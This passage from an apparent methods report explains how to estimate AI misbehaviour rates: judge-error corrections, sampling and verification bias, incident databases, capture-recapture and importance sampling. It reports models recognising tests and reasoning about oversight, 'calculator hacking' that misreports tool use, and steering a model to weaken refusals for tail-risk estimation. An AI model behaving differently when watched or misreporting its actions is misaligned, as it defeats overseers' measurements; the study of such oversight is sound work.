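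If the true share is 10%, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the typical error of the estimate is 1.0 points, compared with 1.3 for the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ reduces it to about 0.9. It starts from the human average and adds λ times the difference between the flagged rate in all the replies and the flagged rate in the sample:

estimate = 10.8 + λ(13.5 − 14.4)

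With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's labels. The best λ here is about 0.65, which gives 10.2%. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the best λ approaches zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge adds little error to the estimate. The Rogan-Gladen correction, by contrast, amplifies error when the judge is poor, because it divides by s − f, which is then small.

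Prediction-powered inference doesn't reliably correct the flagged rate for the company with 100 violations in a million runs. A random sample of 500 runs has a 58% chance of containing neither a violation nor a flag. The measured error is then zero, and the method returns the uncorrected flagged rate of 0.109%. For violations this rare, people need to check a sample that deliberately includes more suspicious runs.

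### A study with raw and adjusted rates

Relins and Birks published one of the few studies that give both the model's figures and the corrected ones. They reviewed 250 pieces of text from the police logs and recorded whether the model's label was right, too strong, too weak or irrelevant. For each label, they calculated how often the review had changed it and to what, and applied these rates to all 3,850 pieces. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times on resampled versions of the review to get the intervals. The table shows the share of incidents with any evidence of each problem.

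| Problem | Raw rate | Adjusted rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

For example, the model had counted stays in a hotel or hospital as signs of homelessness. All four raw rates lie above the adjusted intervals, so an interval based only on the number of logs would have given false confidence. Other errors went in the opposite direction. The share of incidents with strong evidence of mental ill health rose from 12.1% to 17.1% after adjustment, because the review upgraded many cases that the model had been unsure about.

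These intervals account for chance in the sampling of 250 pieces for review, but not for mistakes in the review itself. The reviewers may have agreed with the model's labels too readily because they were judging those labels rather than labelling the pieces from scratch. Correcting a rate also doesn't identify which labels were wrong. Relins and Birks consider the adjusted rates defensible for the whole set of logs but warn against using the model's labels to make decisions about individual incidents.

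### Error rates that differ between groups

The corrections assume that the error rates from the validation set also apply to the cases being counted. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, applied error rates from 164 validated pairs of items to 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that this requires the rates to be constant across all of them. The false positive rate of 3.2% came from three errors on 94 negative pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

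Even exact average rates can produce wrong estimates if the mix of cases changes. Suppose 95% of the invented company's runs are ordinary coding, with a false positive rate of 0.08%. The other 5% are security work, where the rate is 0.48% because harmless security work looks suspicious. The average is 0.10%. If the share of security work doubles, the average rises to 0.12% and the classifier raises 200 more false alarms a day. A company that still assumes 0.10% will estimate about 320 violations instead of 100, even though its agents behave as before.

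Comparisons between two AI models are especially vulnerable to judge error, because a judge may find one model's mistakes easier to spot than the other's. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as one of the judges. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval of 49 to 19 points behind, which excluded the true difference.

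The cause was visible in the validation data. The judge's sensitivity minus its false positive rate, which is the denominator of the correction, was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the gap at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's error rates for each model, with intervals, and make weaker claims when these look bad. This is sensible but may not be enough. On mathematics questions, the error rates looked similar for both models, yet the shared correction still reported a clear difference between them when they were practically tied.

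### Validation data from another period

Old validation data can bias prediction-powered inference even when the Rogan-Gladen correction remains accurate. In the chatbot example, when 10% of replies are rude, the classifier flags 13.5%, which is 3.5 points too many. Suppose the share of rude replies later rises to 20% while the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate stay at 90% and 5%. The classifier then flags 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% of replies. Prediction-powered inference with the old validation sample subtracts 3.5 points and gives 18.5%, which is too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 20%, the true share.

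Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it needs only the classifier's error rates on violations and on harmless cases to stay constant. Prediction-powered inference needs the average error to stay constant, but that changes with prevalence. Relins and Birks's method would also give wrong estimates if prevalence changed, because the chance that a given label is correct depends on how common violations are. If people label a fresh random sample in each period, prediction-powered inference avoids this problem and is usually more precise.

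Neither method is reliable if the judge has changed since it was validated. When a provider updates the model behind a classifier, the company has to run the new version on its labelled cases and recalculate the error rates. It can reuse the human labels as long as the cases still resemble current ones.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat human labels as the truth, but people often disagree. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people decided whether a safety system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 cases, and chose the same action in 85.5% of them. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person labelled how models had handled 105 requests and matched the automated label for 68.6%. The automated labels came from panels of three AI judges, which agreed unanimously in about 75% of cases.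 Agreement among the judges is therefore weak evidence that a person would agree with them.

Some of this agreement is due to chance, especially when most cases are harmless. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts judged whether actions by phone-use agents were safe, and their kappa had a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.85. A third expert reviewed uncertain cases.

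Disagreement between reviewers doesn't show who was right, but even modest error rates can make a count of rare events badly wrong. Suppose the invented company's reviewers check all 1,090 flags and misjudge 10% of both the real violations and the false alarms. They confirm 81 of the 90 real violations and also 100 of the 1,000 false alarms. The company counts 181 violations instead of 90 because there are far more non-violations than violations to misjudge, which is also why the classifier's flags were misleading.

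If three reviewers err independently and the majority decides, a 10% error rate falls to 2.8%. Pinterest requires a new measurement to come close to the majority of three human labels before using it. On test items that policy experts had labelled, majorities of three reduced the false positive rate by 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points in two policy areas, compared with a single trained reviewer. The single reviewer's rate in the first area was therefore at least 1.9%, which is 19 times the invented classifier's rate, although the test items were probably harder than ordinary content. Majorities don't help when all three reviewers misunderstand the policy in the same way, which is one reason to have experts settle the hardest cases.

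After launch, Pinterest keeps sending a random subset of each day's sample to human reviewers. It draws this subset with the same probabilities as the main sample, because the labeller may make more mistakes on popular or risky content than on a convenient set of test items. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. At the invented company, the false positive rate is more than nine-tenths of the measured prevalence. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check how much of the reported rate comes from false positives.

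The company also tests each new labelling model before using it. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, and its false positive rate was 6 points higher. Switching from one to the other would have changed the measured prevalence even if users had posted the same content.

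## Sampling bias: which behaviour is examined and which incidents are reported

Correcting for a classifier's errors gives an accurate rate of rule violations only for the runs it checked. If violations are more common in the runs it didn't check, the corrected rate is too low for the system as a whole.

The population is all the cases an overseer wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every conversation people had with a chatbot in May. The sampling frame is the part of the population that the overseer could examine, and the sample is the part the overseer does examine. A random sample resembles the frame, apart from chance differences, but random sampling does not correct for differences between the frame and the population.

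The error depends on how much of the population lies outside the frame and how much the prevalence there differs. If a share e of the population lies outside, and the prevalence is p₁ inside the frame and p₂ outside it, the true prevalence is (1 − e)p₁ + e·p₂. An overseer who reports p₁ is off by e(p₁ − p₂). Suppose a company can read 70% of its chatbot's conversations and correctly finds that 0.1% of them break a rule. If the prevalence in the other 30% is 1%, the true prevalence is 0.37%, nearly four times what the company reports. If the company knows nothing about the other 30%, it can conclude only that the true prevalence is between 0.07% and 30.07%.

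### Conversations outside the frame

Privacy promises and contracts with business customers can prevent conversations from being examined. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT, using only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats and conversations with OpenAI employees, as well as conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, and the API, through which other companies build the models into their products. They also left out conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process.

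The excluded conversations probably differ from the rest. People may open a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and a coding agent can do kinds of damage that a chatbot can't. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates mainly describe the traffic they kept.

Monitoring only some samples doesn't always cause bias. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported incidents. If a company picks the 20% at random, it can estimate the overall rate of misbehaviour without bias, though it will miss about four in five individual violations. If it picks samples that look risky or are cheap to monitor, the rate it measures applies only to samples like those.

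### Simulating a deployment before release

An unreleased model has no real conversations to sample, so developers test it on prompts they write or select for difficulty. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. They are good for finding failures, but failure rates measured on them are much higher than in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 6.7% of its answers to these prompts and in about 0.11% of its answers to ordinary users.

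Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried ordinary prompts instead. They picked random user messages from conversations with an existing model, deleted everything after them, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model graded the replies, and the researchers used the share of bad ones as their forecast for the new model. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compared the two rates.

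The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, some involving content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime, and others involving conduct, such as inventing facts or misreporting a tool's output.

The simulation was good at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. In the content categories that OpenAI also tests with Challenging Prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and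 Challenging Prompts in 7, a smaller difference.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. They scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. One reason is that many rates barely moved. The forecasts were closer than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other nine. This is of limited use to a company deciding on a release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will change.

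The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that the rate would stay at its previous level of 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of about three.

A forecast can fail because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model is used. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. Any gap between those simulated replies and its real ones must come from differences in the environment, such as a tool that behaves differently. The gap between its simulated replies to old and new openings measures the effect of the changed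 prompts. Differences in the environment caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the environment perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was a software difference, which they have since fixed.

Some environments are much harder to reproduce. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. At first, a model asked to pick the real record out of a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses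 and read-only access to network services, that figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A forecast that matches the measured rates is not evidence that those rates are correct. The researchers used the same grader before and after the release, so the two rates could agree even if the grader missed nine in ten violations both times. Both rates also came from the same part of the traffic, so their agreement provides no information about Enterprise customers or the API.

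The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody thought to measure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of simulated replies would have found it before that model's release. But this is a single example, and the fault was fairly common. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Outside researchers can't read OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that people shared in exchange for free use of older models. They had each of three GPT-5 models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. An outside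 auditor could use forecasts of this quality to learn, for example, which failures are common, but shouldn't rely on them to choose between two similar models.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a test with realistic subject matter may be unrepresentative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9 to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

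Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. Alignment tests check for behaviour such as scheming or cheating. In 1.2 to 26.8% of cases in these tests, depending on the group of tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its chain of thought that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how its work would be overseen in 62 to 76% of the alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Monitors also judged that these thoughts influenced its decisions more in the alignment tests than in simulated deployments.

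In simulated deployments, all three measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. This is probably the method's clearest advantage, because a model that behaves better whenever it notices a test would also behave better on any traditional tests developers added.

### Reviewing only the flagged cases

Williams and colleagues graded random conversations, but most companies have people check only the cases that a monitor has flagged. This causes verification bias. At the invented company, reviewers check the 1,090 runs flagged in a day and find 90 of that day's 100 violations. If they calculate the classifier's sensitivity from those runs alone, they get 90 out of 90, or 100%. They would also get 100% if the classifier had caught only 10 violations, because missed violations can lower the figure only if someone checks runs without a flag.

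The same calculation overstates the false positive rate. All 1,000 harmless runs that the reviewers checked had been flagged, so the classifier appears to flag every harmless run. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns of both errors in medicine, where doctors often perform a definitive but invasive test only on patients whose first test was positive.

Checking a few unflagged cases makes it possible to correct for sampling bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among those biopsied, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

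The usual correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that people without a biopsy are as likely to have cancer as people with the same scan result who had one. On that assumption, two-thirds of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer, or about 67, and so do one-eighth of the 400 people with normal scans, or 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for three screening tests at once, which could suit a company with several monitors.

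The correction is unstable when reviewers find few misses. In the cancer example, finding 2 cancers instead of 5 among the 40 normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity to 77%. Finding 1 would raise it to 87%, and finding none to 100%. Cronin and Vickers point to a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The researchers had found no missed cases, and a single one would have reduced the figure to 70%.

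The invented company would do even worse. Suppose the 998,910 unflagged runs contain 10 violations, and its reviewers check 10,000 of those runs. They have a 90% chance of finding no violations, in which case they would report a sensitivity of 100%. If they find one, they will estimate that the classifier missed about 100 and report a sensitivity of 47%. This sample is very unlikely to produce an estimate close to the true figure of 90%.

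The correction also fails if something other than the monitor's result determines which cases people check. If reviewers look at an unflagged run only after a customer complains, the runs they check will contain more violations than other unflagged runs. Scaling up from them will overestimate how many violations the monitor misses.

Companies can also use a second monitor to look for violations that the first one missed. This widens the search, but anything that both monitors miss stays hidden. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a case of this problem in its comparison of how well people and language models picked relevant papers for a literature review. A later run of GPT-5.4 kept 13 records that none of the four original workflows had put forward. Nobody had established whether those records were relevant, so they didn't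 count as misses for any of the four.

### How an incident reaches a database

Outsiders who want to know how AI systems fail in use often turn to public incident databases. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who submit news articles and other documents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident has to pass before it appears in a database. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the incident must fit the database's definition. Differences at each step multiply. To take invented numbers, if every filter passes 90% of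 one kind of harm and 40% of another, the database will contain 53% of the first and 0.4% of the second, so two equally common harms would appear in a ratio of about 130 to 1.

Mengesha and colleagues contrast two cases. In the first, a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user spreads online until the company apologises, and the incident is likely to be reported. In the second, a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few speak English. No single victim can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having noticed the pattern. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that it probably undercounts slow harms such as emotional dependence, because they rarely produce a single event to report. Every account in it comes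 from an adult or an institution, such as a journalist or a regulator.

The habits of a few contributors also influence the record. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named people had sent in 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that one contributor stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident therefore doesn't reliably measure even how much press attention it received. Almost all the articles are in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another public database, were in the United States and 5.9% in China. These figures partly reflect which newspapers the contributors read.

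Complaints and voluntary reports depend on someone deciding to make them. Doctors who find a diagnostic program useless may ignore it without telling the manufacturer. People may also fear the consequences of reporting. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines aviation accident records from several countries, cites interviews in which pilots in Greece described fear of blame and damage to their careers. The number of complaints can also overstate a problem, since several users may report the same failure.

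A rise in reported incidents may mean only that people are paying more attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, while familiarity may later reduce it. Companies' own figures depend on how much they spend on detection, so a careful company may appear to have more problems than a careless one.

Even the share of recorded incidents that caused harm depends on where the records came from. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent-related events. In the 336 where a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. Removing the ten largest sources raises this to 40%. Security researchers who find a weakness usually report it before anyone is harmed. Only 5 of the 285 records that came from such disclosures and research demonstrations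 involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202. Adding more researchers' reports to a database would therefore make agents look safer even if the agents had not changed.

In the registry, real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants. Kumar and colleagues don't treat this difference as an effect of autonomy, because far more of the records about autonomous systems came from failures in actual use.

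### Missing fields and missing denominators

Reports that do reach a database often lack the details needed to interpret them. Manifold Security counted 59 agent incidents and found that only 12% of disclosures gave the exact model and version, according to IT Brew. Without that information, an overseer can't tell whether two incidents had a common cause, or whether a company is still using the model that failed.

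AI medical devices have a longer record, because American law requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyses 943 such reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. These reports were missing important fields more often than reports about medical devices in general.

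| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Some of the completed fields were misleading. The reports classed two events as deaths, but in both cases the text stated or suggested that the device was not responsible. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Babic and colleagues don't conclude that these products are the worst, because the manufacturers may just be more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often people use each device.

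Some faults can't appear in a report about a single case. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, this is no evidence of a malfunction, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are too high, and a doctor reporting on one patient would have no way to see this.

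The absence of reports isn't strong evidence of safety. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* compared 36 AI devices with reported adverse events to 655 without any. Manufacturers recalled 14 of the first group (39%) and 26 of the second (4%). Reports therefore help to identify devices with problems, but 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no reported adverse event.

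To turn a count of incidents into a rate, an overseer has to divide it by exposure, the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for American users who sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, far too few to establish a trend.

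They then estimated the totals from other sources, mostly OpenAI's figures. By this estimate, such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore grew, although the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%.

These shares are very uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, and OpenAI measured its failure rates on conversations it called challenging. If ordinary conversations about self-harm are easier to handle, both totals are too high, just as Challenging Prompts exaggerate misbehaviour. The direction of change is more believable, as long as the exaggeration was similar in both years. The researchers calculated only a 59% probability that exposure rose while harm per conversation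 fell.

### Estimating unreported incidents

Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, tag and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch carry tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software. For incidents, two lists replace the two catches.

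Suppose a press database contains 60 incidents, a regulator's file contains 40, and 12 appear in both. The press found 12 of the regulator's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all incidents, there were 60/0.3 = 200 in total. The two lists contain 88 different incidents between them, so both missed 112. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ entries, of which m are on both, the estimated total is

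N = n₁n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. It assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other.

Two incident lists usually aren't independent, because the same features make an incident likely to appear on both. Imagine 100 dramatic incidents and 300 quiet ones. Each of two databases independently records 60% of the dramatic incidents and 10% of the quiet ones, so each contains 60 + 30 = 90. On average, they share 36 dramatic incidents and 3 quiet ones. The capture-recapture estimate of the total is then 90 × 90/39, or about 208 incidents, when the true total is 400.

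Estimating the two kinds separately would give the correct totals, 60 × 60/36 = 100 and 30 × 30/3 = 300. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this idea, requiring the lists to be independent only among cases with the same recorded characteristics. This works if the databases record the characteristics that make the lists overlap, which is doubtful when reports often omit even the model's name.

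Dependence can also make the estimate too high. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates that records captured about 62 to 81% of deaths on that route. It warns that if compilers noted only the first few sources for each event, the sources would seem to overlap less than they did. The estimated total would then be too large, because the formula divides by the overlap. The contributor who stopped searching when articles became repetitive could cause the same error in an AI database.

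The counts alone can't show how dependent the two lists are. In the first example, 48 incidents were only in the press database, 28 only in the regulator's file and 12 in both. Let θ be the odds that an incident in the press database is also in the regulator's file, divided by the odds that an incident missing from the database is in the file. The number missing from both lists is then θ × 48 × 28/12 = 112θ. The observed counts fit perfectly with a total of 200 if the lists are independent (θ = 1), 536 if θ is 4, or 144 if θ is 0.5.

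Adding more lists helps only partly. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that, however many lists there are, the estimate depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the data, about how the recorded cases relate to the unrecorded ones. They advise analysts who can't justify any such assumption to give no estimate.

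The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on many of the same news sources, so an estimate of the total number of incidents based on their overlap would probably be too low. It would also leave out incidents that could never have reached the news. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* makes no such estimate for aviation because its lists are not independent. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicate entries while building their registry, and they also warn that duplicates can't be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed.

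A company with access to its own logs can avoid this problem by making one of the lists a random sample. Suppose staff report 60 violations, and reviewers separately check a random 5% of all runs and find 20 violations, including 3 that staff had reported. Random selection makes the second list independent of the first, so staff reports catch about 15% of violations and the total is about 400. The estimate is still subject to chance, and would be 300 if staff had reported 4 of the 20.

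## Estimating failures too rare for a random sample

The random 5% sample in the last example worked because violations were common enough for reviewers to find 20 of them. When violations are rarer, or reviewers can read less, a random sample often contains none.

### What a clean sample rules out

If a share p of runs break a rule, a randomly chosen run is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n such runs are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one violation is therefore

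1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

At the invented company, one run in 10,000 contains a violation (p = 0.0001). A random sample of 10,000 runs therefore contains one violation on average, but only 63% of samples that size contain any, because some contain two or more. A sample of 30,000 runs contains at least one violation 95% of the time.

Reviewers who find no failures can use the same formula to put an upper bound on the failure rate. They set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the prevalence p at which a random sample of n cases would have only a 5% chance of containing no failures. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n random cases contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6.

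For 10,000 runs without a violation, the bound is 0.03%, or 300 violations a day. A simulated deployment of a million conversations, about the size of OpenAI's, would give a bound of 3 per million for any failure that never appeared. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still produce 300 such failures daily.

The number of missed violations is especially hard to bound. If reviewers read 10,000 of the day's 998,910 unflagged runs and find no violations, up to 3/10,000 × 998,910 ≈ 300 may remain, although the true number is 10. The classifier caught 90, so its sensitivity could be from 23% (90/390) to 100%. To lower the bound to 10, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged runs without finding a violation, but a sample that large would contain three of the 10 missed violations on average.

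Pooling several days of samples helps if the agents and their work stay the same. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged runs a day for 30 days and find three violations would estimate 10 misses a day, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 29. All these figures assume reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise 90%, the bound when they find no violations rises from 3/n to 3.3/n.

### Sampling suspicious cases more often

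Reviewers can find more violations with the same effort by concentrating on suspicious runs. In stratified sampling, they divide the runs into groups and draw a random sample from each. They then weight each sampled run by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a run that had a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 runs.

Suppose 10,000 of the unflagged runs scored just below the classifier's threshold. These runs contain 8 of the 10 missed violations, and the other 988,910 runs contain 2. Reviewers read 5,000 runs from each group. They find 4 violations on average in the group near the threshold, and each counts as 2, so the average estimate for that group is 8. In the other group, they have a 1% chance of drawing either violation, but if they draw one, it counts as 988,910/5,000, or about 198.

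On 99 days out of 100, the estimate is around 8, which is slightly too low. On the remaining day it is around 206, nearly all of it from one run. The estimates average 10 over a long period, so the method is unbiased, but a manager who sees 206 might wrongly conclude that the agents have changed.

Sampling suspicious runs more heavily also raises the upper bound on missed violations. With a simple random sample of 10,000 clean runs, the bound was about 300. With only 5,000 clean runs from the less suspicious group, the rule of three gives a bound of almost 600 for that group alone.

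Importance sampling extends this idea by giving every case its own chance of selection. In the Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues describe, an item j with Cⱼ views and a risk score sⱼ from the company's safety models gets the weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

The system draws items with probabilities pⱼ proportional to these weights. The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small positive number ε gives even the least suspicious items some chance of being drawn, since no weighting can correct for items the system could never draw. New items without a score get the day's median score.

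If Yⱼ is 1 for an item labelled as a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated share of views that went to violating content is

Σ(CⱼYⱼ/pⱼ) / Σ(Cⱼ/pⱼ)

Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. An item with a score of 0.9 is then about nine times as likely to enter the sample as an equally viewed item with a score of 0.1, and its views count for a ninth as much. In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with sampling by views alone.

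The score affects only which items the system draws, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues made the score much worse at separating violations from other content. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, but the confidence interval became 63% wider.

Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In the same simulation, with 10,000 draws, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. At γ = 4, an item with a score of 0.1 gets about 6,500 times as much weight as one with a score of 0.9, so a few low-scoring items determine the result.

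Dobi and colleagues monitor this with the effective sample size, (Σa)²/Σa², where a is each sampled item's weight in the estimate. If 100 items have weight 1 and one item has weight 100, the effective sample size is only about 4. In the simulation with γ = 4, the effective sample size was about 1% of the number of draws. They recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations. They also track the number of violations found, because the effective sample size barely changed when the risk score deteriorated.

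### Making a model fail more often

These designs can only find failures that have already happened. A developer can also estimate a failure rate before release by altering the model so that it fails more often, then correcting the estimate for that change.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a model is to answer a given request harmfully. A single answer is a poor guide to that probability. When Meta's Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

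To avoid so many attempts, the researchers shifted the model's internal activations to make refusals less likely. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by p/q, where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the unsafe one. On the requests they tested, the estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

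The calculation is unbiased only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can, and in practice it must produce them fairly often. Suppose the original model gives each of two harmful answers once in 10,000 attempts, so its true failure rate is 2 in 10,000. The unsafe version gives the first answer once in 10 attempts and the second once in 100,000. In 1,000 attempts, it produces the first about 100 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.001, so together they add about 1 in 10,000 to the estimate. It will probably never produce the second, which leaves the estimate at about half the true rate. If it produces the second once, that answer has a weight of 10 and raises the estimate to about 101 in 10,000, roughly 50 times the true rate.

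*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It can occur even when the altered model fails often, because the model may produce one kind of failure many times and miss another.

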